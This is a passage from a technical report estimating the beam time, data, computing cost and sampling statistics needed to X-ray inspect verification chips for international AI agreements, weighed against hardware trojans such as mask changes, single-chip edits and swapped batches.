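Near-field ptychography goes further in the same direction. The sample sits beyond the focus, where the beam has spread out, and a camera with millions of pixels records a magnified shadow with interference fringes, so each field needs only a few positions. Wirtensohn and colleagues used a camera with 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. They also reversed the usual scan order by rotating the sample continuously through all angles at one position before stepping to the next, so the stage stops once per position instead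 of once per position at every angle.

This could suit the small die. If the camera records 16 positions per field at 100 frames per second, a typical rate for the cameras at MAX IV, recording four square millimetres at 50 nanometres would take about 38 hours. Nobody has tried it on a die. Fringes that fall outside the camera are known to blur the edges of each field, and thick samples need multislice reconstruction.

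Scanning with several beams at once also reduces the number of frames. A row of small lenses focuses separate beams on different parts of the chip, and their diffraction patterns overlap on a single detector. If the beams differ in shape, software can work out which beam produced which part of the pattern. A scan with five beams would need as few as one-fifth of the frames.

Five beams need not be coherent with each other, so they can use neighbouring parts of the light that the slits would otherwise block. Splitting one coherent beam into five would instead leave each with a fifth of the photons. The old Swiss source had plenty of this extra light, but the new rings have much less. At the emittance measured at HEPS, the horizontal spread leaves room for about five or six beams.

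Recovering five pictures from one set of pixels takes more computing. It also usually requires more overlap between positions, which cancels part of the saving. Photons from all five beams add noise to every pixel, which most harms the faint outer speckles that carry the finest detail. Several beams are therefore most useful for coarser scans, which have more photons than they need.

### Frame time beside photon time

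The table compares the time to record the frames with the time to deliver the photons. The frame times assume 10,000 frames per second, steps of 1 micrometre and the number of angles that the laminography formula gives. The photon times assume copper wiring and a beam that hits the chip face-on.

| Die and resolution | Frame time | Photon time, new ring and undulator | Photon time, full 10,000-fold gain |
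|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 50 nm | 66 days | 30 hours | 18 minutes |
| Large, 20 nm | 160 days | 7 weeks | 12 hours |
| Large, 4 nm | 2.2 years | 83 years | 10 months |
| Small, 50 nm | 63 hours | 72 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Small, 20 nm | 7 days | 47 hours | 28 minutes |
| Small, 4 nm | 33 days | 3.3 years | 12 days |

Photon time and frame time are both proportional to the die's area, so its size doesn't affect which is longer. Resolution does affect it, because photon time grows with the inverse fourth power of the resolution, while frame time, at a fixed step, grows only with the inverse. With the new ring and undulator, the two times are equal at about 13 nanometres. Frame time is longer at 50 and 20 nanometres, and photon time is longer at 4. With the full gain in flux, frame time would be longer at all three resolutions.

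At 20 nanometres, longer steps make photon time the limit. With a beam 12 micrometres wide and steps of 4 micrometres, the frame time for the large die falls to 10 days, while the photon time is seven weeks. At 50 nanometres, frame time would still be the limit, at about four days for the large die and four hours for the small one. At 4 nanometres, a 12-micrometre beam would need a detector with 144 million pixels.

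Those longer steps require a stage speed of 40 millimetres per second. At the 4 millimetres per second that Argonne has demonstrated, moving the large die would take about 100 days at 20 nanometres, which is longer than it would take to record the frames or deliver the photons. The small die at 50 nanometres would take about 39 hours, nearly all of it spent waiting for the stage.

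## How much data a die produces and what reconstruction costs

A scan of the large die with 1-micrometre steps and 2,000 angles produces 200 billion frames. At 512 by 512 pixels per frame and 2 bytes per pixel, that is about 100 petabytes (100 million gigabytes) of raw data. The finished image is much smaller, at about 2 petabytes. This assumes voxels 10 nanometres wide, half the width of a scan's 20-nanometre resolution, which gives 500 trillion voxels in the circuit layer at 4 bytes each. Recording only whether each voxel contains metal takes one bit per voxel, or about 60 terabytes.

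The raw data are 50 times larger than the image because the scan measures every part of the chip many times. When the step is a third of the beam's width and the detector is just large enough to record the speckles, each resolution-sized square of the chip accounts for 144 pixel readings per view. At LamNI's tilt, the number of views is about 5.7 times the number of resolution elements stacked in the circuit's depth. Multiplying these gives

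raw data ≈ 144 × 5.7 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.6 kilobytes per resolution element.

A wider beam doesn't change this figure. Halving the resolution length produces eight times as much data.

| Die and resolution | Raw data | After tenfold compression | Finished volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 50 nm | 260 terabytes | 26 terabytes | 5 terabytes |
| Small, 20 nm | 4 petabytes | 400 terabytes | 80 terabytes |
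| Large, 50 nm | 6.5 petabytes | 650 terabytes | 130 terabytes |
| Large, 20 nm | 100 petabytes | 10 petabytes | 2 petabytes |
| Large, 4 nm | 13,000 petabytes | 1,300 petabytes | 250 petabytes |

### Moving and storing the data

At 10,000 frames per second, the detector sends out 5.2 gigabytes (42 gigabits) per second. That rate is no longer unusual. *Ptychopy* (2022) reports 6 gigabytes per second from a detector at the old Argonne ring. A single 100-gigabit-per-second link, common at large laboratories, could carry the detector's output. The large CITIUS detector would need about 1,400 gigabits per second at 2 bytes per pixel.

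Storage is a bigger problem. *HPC AI Enabled Science at the Advanced Photon Source* (Cherukara, 2024) shows the synchrotron linked to a supercomputing centre with a 100-petabyte store called Eagle. The raw data from one large die would fill Eagle. If disks and their servers cost $30 per terabyte, storing those data would cost about $3 million.

Compression can greatly reduce the amount of data. Strempfer and colleagues estimate that their lossless method shrinks data by a factor of 1.2 to 40. Bright frames whose central beam spreads over many pixels compress worst. The group expects its design to achieve at least a factor of 10 for frames with 100,000 to a million photons, and each frame in the 20-nanometre scan contains about a million. Ordinary computers could also compress the data after it leaves the detector. On the group's five real datasets, the lossless version of the JPEG 2000 image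 format achieved factors of 3.4 to 55.

Storing the square root of each count saves more space. Strempfer's group tested this on a simulated object with 14-nanometre details. It did no visible damage to the image in bright frames, and in faint ones, rounding the root down gave a sharper image than the unaltered counts. A pixel that should receive one photon sometimes receives two or three by chance, and rounding down turns these back into one. The group cautions that other errors may hide this benefit in a real experiment.

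Another option is to store a list of where each photon landed instead of a full frame. Each position in a 512 by 512 pixel frame takes 18 bits, so a million photons take about 2.3 megabytes, over four times the size of the uncompressed frame. The list is smaller only when a frame contains fewer than about 230,000 photons. This method works well for faint electron microscope data. *Guided progressive reconstructive imaging* (2025) reports processing such lists in 2 microseconds per scan position on one consumer graphics card, a third of the recording time.

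The inspector could also delete the frames once the computer has turned them into flat views. The 2,000 views of the large die would take up 8 petabytes, with 10-nanometre pixels and 4 bytes per pixel. But without the frames, nobody could repeat the reconstruction with better software or check the original measurements against the design. Keeping the frames after tenfold compression would cost about $300,000 at the assumed price, a small expense for an inspection whose result a rival state might dispute.

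### From patterns to a volume

Reconstruction starts with phase retrieval, the rounds of correction that turn each view's diffraction patterns into a flat picture. Zheng, Kamdin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Augmented Acceleration of Iterative Ptychographic Reconstruction*, calculate each trial pattern by multiplying the trial beam by the matching patch of the trial image and taking a Fourier transform. One round covers all the frames, and the total work is roughly

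frames × pixels per frame × rounds × beam modes × slices.

Imperfect coherence and the motion of the chip both add beam modes, and each mode needs its own Fourier transform. The fast scan at 10 millimetres per second would need 50 modes at a resolution of 20 nanometres, compared with the three Zheng's group used, so it could take about 17 times as much computing. Shorter exposures reduce the number of modes but waste light, so a brighter beam could reduce the computing even when it doesn't shorten the scan.

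The number of rounds varies just as widely. Butcher, Finizio and colleagues (2025), in *Soft X-ray Ptychography with SOPHIE*, used 1,300 rounds with three modes for a test pattern. They also describe saving work by determining the shape of the beam once, on a sample that scatters strongly, and starting later reconstructions from it. A die scan could do the same, because the beam is nearly identical across its millions of patches.

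The next step is to align the views, which are slightly shifted relative to one another because the stage never returns to exactly the same position. The program uses a trial volume to calculate what each view should look like, then shifts the real view to match. It also removes any false slope in the phase across the view, which phase retrieval alone can't rule out.

Finally, the program combines the views into a volume. The simplest method, back-projection, spreads each view back through the volume along the beam direction and adds up the results, so the program can add each view as soon as it is aligned. Further processing fills in some of the missing cone.

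The number of slices depends on the depth of field. One is enough at 20 nanometres, but the multislice method would need about 15 at 4 nanometres. According to Du and colleagues, the program can then either merge the slices into one flat view and combine the views as usual, or fit a single three-dimensional volume directly to all the patterns. Fitting the whole volume is more accurate, but the computers can no longer process the views separately because every view changes the same volume.

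### Measured speeds

Nearly all of this work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that also train AI models. *A unified self-supervised framework for single-frame Fresnel CDI and overlapped ptychography* (2026) reports that ordinary iterative software processes 0.1 to 1 patterns per second on standard hardware. At one pattern per second, the large die would take more than 6,000 years on one machine.

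GPUs are faster, as four published reconstructions show. The first two are of real chips.

| Reconstruction | Frame size | Rounds | Beam modes | Frames per second on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argonne strip scan, 2022 | 128 × 128 | 600 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Swiss scan with 2,000 angles, 2023 | 512 × 512 | 1,000 | not stated | 2.7 |
| Zheng and colleagues, 2026 | 512 × 512 | 100 | 3 | 9.0 |
| Dong and colleagues, 2026 | 970 × 970 | 100 assumed | 4 | 4.9 |

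Dong's team measured 1.7 seconds per round for 841 frames on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Their frames have 3.6 times as many pixels as Zheng's, so per pixel their program ran about twice as fast. *PtyRAD* (2025) compared several GPUs and found that reconstruction speed closely followed how fast each could move data in and out of its memory, not how fast it could calculate. Processors with faster memory should therefore shorten reconstruction.

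*Attentional Ptycho-Tomography* reports that scanning the Argonne strip took 12.5 hours, while phase retrieval took 362 hours on eight GPUs. Keeping up with the scan would have required about 230 GPUs. At the same rate per unit area, phase retrieval for one square centimetre would take about 120 million GPU-hours. The scan sampled the strip very densely, though, at about 26 beam positions per square micrometre, compared with one in the 200-billion-frame scan.

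The Swiss scan used fewer positions than that, about one for every 5 square micrometres. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* reports 4 hours of phase retrieval on ten GPUs for a scan that took 11 hours to measure, so the GPUs could have processed the data as fast as it was collected. At that rate, one square centimetre would take about 4 million GPU-hours, though the GPUs were a 2016 model and the program ran 1,000 iterations.

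### What a die would cost to reconstruct

The estimates below use the per-pixel speeds from 2026. Dong's speeds give the lower figures and Zheng's the higher ones. All the estimates assume 100 rounds, three or four beam modes, a single slice and $2 per GPU-hour. The last column shows how many GPUs would keep pace with a detector running at 10,000 frames per second.

| Die and resolution | GPU-hours | Cost | GPUs needed to keep pace |
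|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 50 nm | 8,000 to 15,000 | $16,000 to $31,000 | 120 to 240 |
| Small, 20 nm | 120,000 to 240,000 | $240,000 to $480,000 | 600 to 1,100 |
| Large, 50 nm | 200,000 to 380,000 | $400,000 to $770,000 | 120 to 240 |
| Large, 20 nm | 3 million to 6 million | $6 million to $12 million | 600 to 1,100 |
| Large, 4 nm | 380 million to 750 million | $760 million to $1.5 billion | 20,000 to 39,000 |

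The number of rounds is the weakest assumption. With 1,000 rounds, as in the Swiss scan, reconstructing the large die at 20 nanometres would cost $60 million to $120 million. At 4 nanometres, 15 slices would raise the cost to more than $10 billion. The Swiss group's method for extending the depth of field could avoid much of that increase, because it makes the correction when combining the views.

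Some of the rounds are unnecessary. Zheng's group trained a neural network on more than 7,000 old datasets to turn the rough picture after five rounds into a nearly finished one. The program applies the network once, then returns to ordinary rounds to make the picture match the measured patterns again. This made reconstruction 1.5 times faster on one test sample and 1.8 times faster on another. At the group's beamline in Berkeley, the time per view in a 74-view scan fell from 153 seconds to 41, partly because the standard 200 rounds were more than the data required.

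Combining the views into a volume takes more computing time. Argonne's program took an hour on eight GPUs to build a volume of 3.3 billion voxels from 349 views in ten rounds. At the same speed, a single pass of back-projection for the large die would take about 350,000 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth of the time for phase retrieval. Each round calculates the views and then projects the errors back, so ten rounds would take 20 times as long as a single pass, and as much GPU time as the phase retrieval.

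Taking fewer views doesn't always save computing either. ADePt, the network that reconstructed a chip from 125 views instead of 2,000, reportedly cut the computing time from 4.3 hours to 55 minutes. But GPU memory limited its result to a block 4.36 micrometres wide, about a fiftieth of the patch the microscope had scanned. If every block took as long, covering the patch would take about 92 GPU-hours, compared with about 52 for the ordinary method with 2,000 views. On a whole die, ADePt could therefore save months of measuring but require more computing.

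### Reconstruction while the scan is running

Several laboratories now reconstruct images as the frames arrive. Gao, Karakuzu and colleagues (2025), in *X-ray Ptychography at the Edge*, did this with ordinary iterative software at Brookhaven National Laboratory. SciPy's *Edge processing of X-ray ptychography* (2025) reports that their server, with a single A100 data-centre GPU, kept up with a detector running at 1,000 to 2,000 frames per second. The frames went straight to the server's memory instead of passing through files. According to the slides in *Instrumental Edge*, researchers saw a result after 5 to 10 seconds instead of 60 to 90.

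At that speed, the large die would take 28,000 to 56,000 GPU-hours, or about $55,000 to $110,000. This is about a hundredth of the estimate from Zheng's and Dong's measurements. The Brookhaven system is meant to give researchers quick feedback during an experiment, and images for that purpose can probably be made with fewer rounds, fewer modes or smaller frames. Its speed therefore doesn't prove that the final image could be made this cheaply. Quick images would still be useful in an inspection, because they would reveal a failed scan within seconds and show where to look again.

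Neural networks can be faster still, because they turn each pattern into a patch of image in one step. *Deep learning at the edge enables real-time streaming ptychographic imaging* (Babu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes one running beside a detector at Argonne. A palm-sized computer handled 100 frames per second at 512 by 512 pixels, and a workstation GPU was fast enough for 2,000 per second at 128 by 128. The rate for the larger frames was limited by the detector control computer's network connection of 1 gigabit per second. Cherukara reports that Argonne had reached 8,000 per second with the small frames by 2024.

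*Towards generalizable deep ptychography neural networks* (2025) compares a neural network with 500 rounds of iterative software on data from a real chip. The network took about 1 second to process 9,466 frames, and the software took 470 seconds. *Real-Time Atomic-Resolution Electron Phase Imaging without Probe Calibration via Ptychography-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for electron microscope data. Its method took 0.27 milliseconds per frame on a modest GPU, compared with 54 milliseconds for 15 iterative rounds.

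The faster method lowers image quality. At 2,000 frames per second, the image from Babu's network scored 86% for similarity to the iterative one. The score stayed above 80% even when the beam spots no longer overlapped, although ordinary ptychography needs them to overlap. However, the samples were etched test patterns, and the network was trained on other parts of the same sample. Its errors were larger on unfamiliar shapes until it was trained on more data. Zheng's group points out that a one-step network never checks its image against the measured pattern. For a trojan search, such networks are better suited to a live preview than to the final image.

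### Splitting the work

Phase retrieval is easy to divide among many processors because each pattern depends only on the small area under the beam. Suppose the computer cuts each view of the large die into tiles 100 micrometres wide and treats each tile as a separate job. Each tile has 10,000 beam positions, and the 2,000 views make 20 million jobs. Extending each tile by 5 micrometres on every side, so that neighbouring tiles overlap, adds about 21% to the work.

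Giving each GPU its own tile is better than sharing one tile among several. When Zheng's group split a single reconstruction among four GPUs, it ran only 2.7 times as fast, because the GPUs had to keep exchanging results. But each tile then has to fit in one GPU's memory. In Dong's reconstruction, 2.9 gigabytes of patterns took up 18.5 gigabytes of GPU memory. The software described in *phaser* (2025) runs fastest when it handles many beam positions at once, but then it needs more memory.

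The tiles are independent until the computer joins them. Each tile can have its own overall phase and false slope, so the program has to match these along the borders, or the seams will look like faint edges. Small position errors also add up. If each join is off by a random 5 nanometres, the far side of a row of 100 tiles will be off by about 50 nanometres. This gradual drift doesn't affect a wiring check, because every wire still meets its continuation. But a single bad join could cut a wire in the image or connect two that are separate in the chip.

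Phase retrieval stores the data view by view, but reconstructing a block of the circuit requires a small piece of each of the 2,000 views, so the data must be rearranged first. Rearranging 8 petabytes takes about 22 hours on a storage system that moves 100 gigabytes per second. The blocks can then be reconstructed almost independently. Each needs only a narrow margin of data from its neighbours, because the tilted beam shifts the top of the circuit by only about 9 micrometres relative to the bottom.

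### Schedule or budget

Because the processing can be split across many GPUs, computing need not delay a 20-nanometre scan of the large die. At 10,000 frames per second, recording the 200 billion frames would take about 230 days, and 600 to 1,100 GPUs could process them as they arrived. Polaris, a supercomputer linked to the Argonne synchrotron, was built with 2,240 GPUs. If better detectors and stages cut the scan to 10 days, keeping up would take roughly 13,000 to 25,000. Few synchrotrons have access to that many, but large AI companies do, and renting more GPUs for a shorter time costs about the same in total.

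The budget is a more serious obstacle. Reconstructing the large die at 20 nanometres would cost $6 million to $12 million, which is 5 to 10 times the cost of seven weeks on a dedicated beamline (about $1.2 million). A state could pay that for a few dies but probably not for thousands. For the small die at 50 nanometres, the computing costs no more than about $31,000, and a modest cluster could keep pace. At 4 nanometres, computing would limit both the budget and the schedule, as the beam and the detector already do.

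### From an image to a list of wires

To check the circuit, software has to convert the finished volume into a netlist, a list of what is connected to what. It does this by deciding which voxels are metal, following each wire through its vias and identifying the transistors at the bottom. Nobody has timed this step on an X-ray image of a whole die, because no such image exists.

The first part should be cheap, since the program processes each voxel only a few times. Assuming one GPU can classify 10 million voxels per second, the 500 trillion voxels of the large die would take about 14,000 GPU-hours and cost $28,000. Chip designers already run a check similar to comparing the netlist with the intended one. They run it on the layout of every chip before manufacture, and it usually takes hours or days.

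Correcting mistakes could take longer than either. A die with 10 billion transistors has at least as many vias, and misreading one via can break a connection in the reconstructed circuit or create a false one. If the software misreads one via in a million, it will make 10,000 errors. A person who spent a minute checking each would need about 170 hours. At one error in 10,000 vias, checking would take 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

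An inspector who has the design file can avoid much of this by comparing the shapes in each tile with the file, without first writing out a netlist. The comparison can start as soon as the first blocks of the volume are ready, and a misread via then affects only one spot instead of an entire wire.

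## Whether every verification chip can be checked or only a sample

A beamline could check only about 20 chips a year if each scan took ten days, which would be fast for a die of one square centimetre. An agreement on AI could involve thousands or millions of verification chips, depending on where they sit in a data centre. If inspectors can't scan them all, they have to rely on sampling, which works well against some kinds of cheating and hardly at all against others.

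### How many chips an agreement would involve

Harack and colleagues write that the world has millions of AI accelerators, the processors that do most AI computing, and will soon have tens of millions. TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* (2026) cites an estimate by the financial firm Fubon that Nvidia supplied 8.2 million data-centre processors in a recent year. Josh You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in one quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter.

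Many statistics give computing power instead of the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, or the computing power of 15 million Nvidia H100 processors. The number of chips can be much lower because newer chips are more powerful. For example, the 800,000 Google chips amount to 2 million H100-equivalents. The newsletter *Weekly*, citing the New York Times, gives about 1.16 million H100-equivalents for Chinese companies at the end of 2025. China may have more chips than that because many Chinese chips are weaker than an H100.

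An agreement need not cover every accelerator. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that a state could spread a forbidden training run over many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too. The examples below assume one million accelerators.

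The number of verification chips also depends on how many accelerators each one monitors. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a "guarantee processor" that sits between an AI chip and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Each AI chip could have its own, or several could share one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds that the checking hardware could go into network cards or switches instead. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 accelerators with fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. One device on that slow link could monitor the whole group.

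| Arrangement | Devices for one million accelerators |
|---|---|
| One per accelerator | 1,000,000 |
| One per server of 8 accelerators | 125,000 |
| One per rack of 72 accelerators | 13,900 |
| One per group of 128, on its outside link | 7,800 |

A device may contain more than one chip that needs checking. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and letting them vote, which would triple the numbers in the table. Memory chips that hold the device's basic software could also hide a trojan.

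### What the proposals say about inspection

The proposals call for checking only a sample of chips. Scher and Thiergart want international inspectors to confirm that "a small number of randomly selected fabricated chips" match the intended design. *Technical Options* proposes publishing the design of the guarantee processor and comparing it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. Baker and colleagues suggest removing the layers of randomly sampled chips one by one and scanning each layer, which they count among the more ambitious measures.

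*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends testing about one finished device in 1,000 and imaging the chips in detail, though perhaps only in some of the devices tested. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, a sample of that size would have a 63% chance of including at least one. (A footnote describes the formula for this figure as the chance of sampling none, but the formula gives the chance of sampling at least one.) If inspectors imaged only a tenth of the sampled chips, the chance of imaging an altered one would fall to about 10%.

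These proposals give no X-ray scan rate or time per chip where they describe the checks. Checking one in 1,000 of a million devices would require 1,000 scans. On one beamline, that could take ten months or 50 years, depending on the chip and the equipment.

### Scanning the whole fleet

The table below is based on 200 days, or 4,800 hours, of scanning a year at each beamline. The first and fourth rows use the stage speed that Argonne has demonstrated, and the second and last use a speed ten times faster. The ten-day scan also needs most of the forecast gain in flux. The seven-day scan would use the lens-based microscope of Nikitin's team, with automatic alignment. No one has yet done any of these whole-die scans.

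| Die and resolution | Time per die | Chips per beamline per year | Beamline-years for 1,000,000 chips | Beamline-years for 7,800 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, 20 nm | 100 days | 2 | 500,000 | 3,900 |
| Large, 20 nm | 10 days | 20 | 50,000 | 390 |
| Small, 50 nm | 7 days | 29 | 35,000 | 270 |
| Small, 50 nm | 39 hours | 123 | 8,100 | 63 |
| Small, 50 nm | 4 hours | 1,200 | 830 | 6.5 |

If about 30 beamlines worldwide did nothing else, scanning a million small dies would take 28 years at 4 hours per die, or 270 years at 39 hours. Chips would also be made faster than the beamlines could scan them. If each accelerator had one verification chip, scanning the verification chips for the Google accelerators that Broadcom shipped in one quarter would take 670 beamline-years, even at the fastest rate.

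Seven dedicated beamlines could check all 7,800 small dies in a year at 4 hours a die. At the earlier estimate of $5 million a year for each beamline, the beam time would cost about $33 million. Reconstructing the images, at $16,000 to $31,000 a die, would cost another $125 million to $240 million. Together, these would add less than 1% to the cost of a million accelerators, which is $30 billion at an assumed $30,000 each.

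Checking every large die is infeasible in any of these arrangements. Even with one device per 128 accelerators and ten-day scans, 30 beamlines would take 13 years, and the owners would probably have replaced the hardware by then.

### How large a sample has to be

Suppose a fraction f of the chips carry an alteration and inspectors scan n chips at random. Each pick avoids the altered chips with probability 1 − f, so all n picks avoid them with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

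1 − (1 − f)^n.

This assumes that a scan always reveals the change and that the sample is a small part of the fleet. The next table gives the number of scans needed for a 95% chance and the beam time they would take.

| Share altered | Scans needed | Small die, 4 hours | Small die, 39 hours | Large die, 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 days | 47 days | 1.5 beamline-years |
| 1% | 299 | 50 days | 2.4 beamline-years | 15 beamline-years |
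| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2.5 beamline-years | 24 beamline-years | 150 beamline-years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 25 beamline-years | 240 beamline-years | 1,500 beamline-years |

Dividing 3 by the altered share gives the approximate number of scans needed. This number doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, so 299 scans test a fleet of 30,000 chips as well as one of 3 million, provided that 1% are altered in both cases.

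The time it takes to scan a die determines how common an alteration must be for a year of inspection to be likely to find it. At 10 days a die, one beamline scans 20 chips a year and has a 95% chance of finding an alteration only if it is in at least about 14% of the chips. At 39 hours a die, this threshold falls to about 2.4%, and at 4 hours to about 0.25%.

The chance of finding an altered chip grows with each year of sampling. If 5% of the chips are altered, scanning 20 chips a year gives a 64% chance of finding at least one in the first year and a 95% chance within three years. That might be enough to deter a state that fears exposure, but the altered chips could have been running for years before one was found.

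### When a scan misses the change

If a scan reveals an alteration with probability d, the chance of catching at least one becomes

1 − (1 − f × d)^n.

In tests by Puschner's group, the software found only half of the replaced logic cells on the 28 nanometre chip. If a scan has a one-half chance of detecting an altered chip, and 1% of chips are altered, inspectors need 598 scans instead of 299.

But this formula assumes that misses are independent. If every altered chip carries the same change and the method cannot detect it, every scan will miss it. For example, a trojan made by altering the doping of a few transistors would not show up in images of the wiring. If there is an even chance that the attacker has found such a blind spot, no number of scans can raise the chance of detection above 50%. It is better to examine some of the chips with a different method, such as an electron microscope,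 than to repeat the same scan many more times.

Scanning only part of each chip has a similar effect on the formula. If inspectors scan a random tenth of each die, d is one tenth for a compact trojan, so they need about ten times as many chips but no more beam time in total. Setup would take longer, though, because someone has to mount and align ten times as many samples.

False alarms also use beam time. If each chip had as many false alarms as Puschner's 28 nanometre chip, the second look would take 60 hours per chip, or almost four beamline-years for a sample of 299.

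### Changes to the masks and changes to single chips

A factory prints each layer of a chip through a mask, a plate that carries the layer's pattern. If someone alters the design before the factory makes the masks, every chip from those masks has the same change. One complete scan is then enough to find it, and a few more guard against errors. Inspectors can also divide the work among ten beamlines running at once, each scanning a different tenth of the die on a different chip.

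A change to the masks is also hard to keep secret. A specialist in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in the company would normally know about such a change, because it requires several approvals and engineers test the resulting chips for anomalies. A state that controls the factory could pick loyal staff, but it would still need several of them.

The factory could alter a mask without altering every chip. A full-sized mask has room for about 200 copies of the small reference die, and the factory could put the trojan in only one of them. Only 0.5% of the chips would then carry it, and a random sample would need 598 scans for a 95% chance of finding one. Inspectors would do better to take one chip from each position on the mask, because 200 scans would then cover every pattern. To know which position a chip came from, they would have to watch the factory cut up the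 wafer (the disc of silicon on which it makes the chips) or have a different number printed into each position.

An attacker can also alter chips without changing the masks. Engineers use a focused beam of ions to cut and join wires on individual finished chips, usually to test a repair to a design. Each chip takes skilled work, so altering thousands would be a large operation, but altering one would not. It would be easier still to have a second, altered batch made in secret and replace some of the inspected chips with chips from it. No scan done before the swap could detect this.

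### How many altered chips a cheating state would need

A state that wants to hide a large training run has to falsify the evidence from every accelerator it uses. Suppose it needs 10,000 of the million. If each accelerator has its own verification chip, the state has to alter 1% of the chips. If one device monitors 128 accelerators, the state has to alter only about 80 devices, but that is still 1% of the total. In both cases, 299 scans give inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the dies are small and made on an old node, scanning that many within a year could be practical with two or three beamlines at 39 hours per die, or with one beamline at 4 hours per die.

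One altered chip may be enough to steal secrets. Harack and colleagues give the example of an altered piece of hardware inside a protected group of AI chips, where it could read large amounts of unencrypted data. If one chip in a fleet of 7,800 is altered, a sample of 299 has a 4% chance of including it. A 95% chance requires scanning 7,410 chips, nearly the whole fleet. Harack's group concludes that inspecting finished chips cannot guard against this threat. That is right for large fleets of complex chips, but the arithmetic for small dies allows for an exception.

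Distributing the chips at random helps against some attacks. *International Security Applications* proposes giving each customer as random a selection of devices as possible, so that nobody can arrange to receive an altered batch. If 1% of chips are altered and an attack needs all three voting chips in a device to be altered, the chance that it could work on any one device is one in a million. If two altered chips are enough to form a majority, the chance is about one in 3,400. But voting protects only the result, so a single altered chip that reads secret data can still try to leak it.

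### Chips designed for inspection

The case for checking every chip depends on designing the chip to be easy to inspect. The inspection needs a small die with copper wiring on an old node, silicon thin enough for the beam, and no solder bumps in front of the circuits that matter. Designers can also avoid using pairs of logic cells that look alike. Craig and Asadi list "design for inspection" as a research goal for chip packaging, meaning packages that make defects easier to see and locate in X-ray images.

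A chip that will be used after a 50-nanometre scan has to survive a dose of about 50,000 gray, which would probably ruin an ordinary chip. Verification chips could probably be designed to survive it. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva use 130-nanometre chips that they designed to withstand more than a million gray. But nobody has tested whether a verification chip survives such a scan. If the scan ruins the chips, only a sample can be checked, because checking every chip would leave none to install.

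Harack and colleagues expect that chips simple enough to verify after manufacture will perform worse than the newest ones, especially in AI computing and the networks that connect AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* is more hopeful about a separate monitoring computer, because that computer does less demanding work than the AI chip beside it.

How much less demanding depends on the job. *Technical Options* says the guarantee processor should ideally be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing blocks in Nvidia's Blackwell processor. Blackwell has 208 billion transistors, and 1/192 of that is about 1.1 billion. The small reference die has room for perhaps 2 or 3 million, several hundred times fewer, and they switch more slowly, so it could not repeat the AI chip's calculations at anywhere near full speed.

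One small die also can't check all the traffic on a fast network link. A modern network card runs at 800 gigabits per second, according to the same report. If the small die runs at 100 million ticks per second and handles 256 bits at each tick, it processes about 26 gigabits per second. Covering the whole link would take 31 such dies, and scanning them at 4 hours each would take five days. Alternatively, one die could check a random 3% of the traffic.

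A slow chip is much better suited to the link between a group of accelerators and the outside. Scher and Thiergart's groups of 128 accelerators have a deliberately slow link that can carry a model's answers to users but not the data that groups must exchange during training. The chip would only have to record what passes and sign the record. This arrangement also needs the fewest devices. A full check is therefore most plausible for this job and least plausible for a chip that has to follow everything an accelerator does.

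Another way to simplify the inspection is to use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of many identical blocks that the user connects into a circuit after manufacture. *Technical Options* says that an FPGA's regular structure might make irregularities easier to find, and that users can arrange the same circuit in many different ways, so the factory can't know where to put a trojan. However, an FPGA needs very roughly 20 to 40 times the area of a fixed circuit for the same work. A circuit that would have filled the small reference die would fill about a square centimetre or more on an FPGA, and X-raying one square centimetre at the 39-hour pace takes about 41 days.

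Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only certain components, such as the block that holds the secret keys. If that block covers one square millimetre of the large reference die, the scan takes one day instead of 100, and a beamline can check 200 chips a year. But they warn that a verified block could be a decoy that the rest of the chip bypasses. Inspectors would also have to follow the block's connections to the rest of the die.

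Supporters of sampling can reply that supervising production is cheaper. A 200-millimetre wafer yields about 7,000 small dies, so a million dies come from about 140 wafers, and inspectors from both sides could watch the entire run. *International Security Applications* proposes cameras, inspectors from each group of member states and machines that will not make any other design. The scans then only have to confirm that the supervision worked, and a few hundred may be enough. But this approach depends entirely on supervision, which a state with its own chip industry has strong reasons to defeat.

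### Destroying the sample instead

Inspectors who check only a sample do not need those chips back, so they can use the usual destructive method of grinding and electron microscopy, which is sharp enough to show the transistors too.

Baker and colleagues don't say how long this takes per die, but we can estimate it from the speeds that Puschner's group measured. At the group's speed on the 90 nanometre chip, imaging one layer of the small reference die takes about 65 hours. The five levels of metal, the vias between them and the transistors make about ten layers, so one microscope needs about 27 days per die, excluding the grinding.

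An electron microscope costs very roughly $1 million, so the $20 million price of a beamline would buy about 20 of them. If each runs for 8,000 hours a year, together they can image about 250 small dies a year. A beamline can image 123 a year if each die takes 39 hours, or 1,200 if each takes 4 hours. On these assumptions, X-rays are the faster choice for sampling if a small die takes less than about 20 hours to scan.

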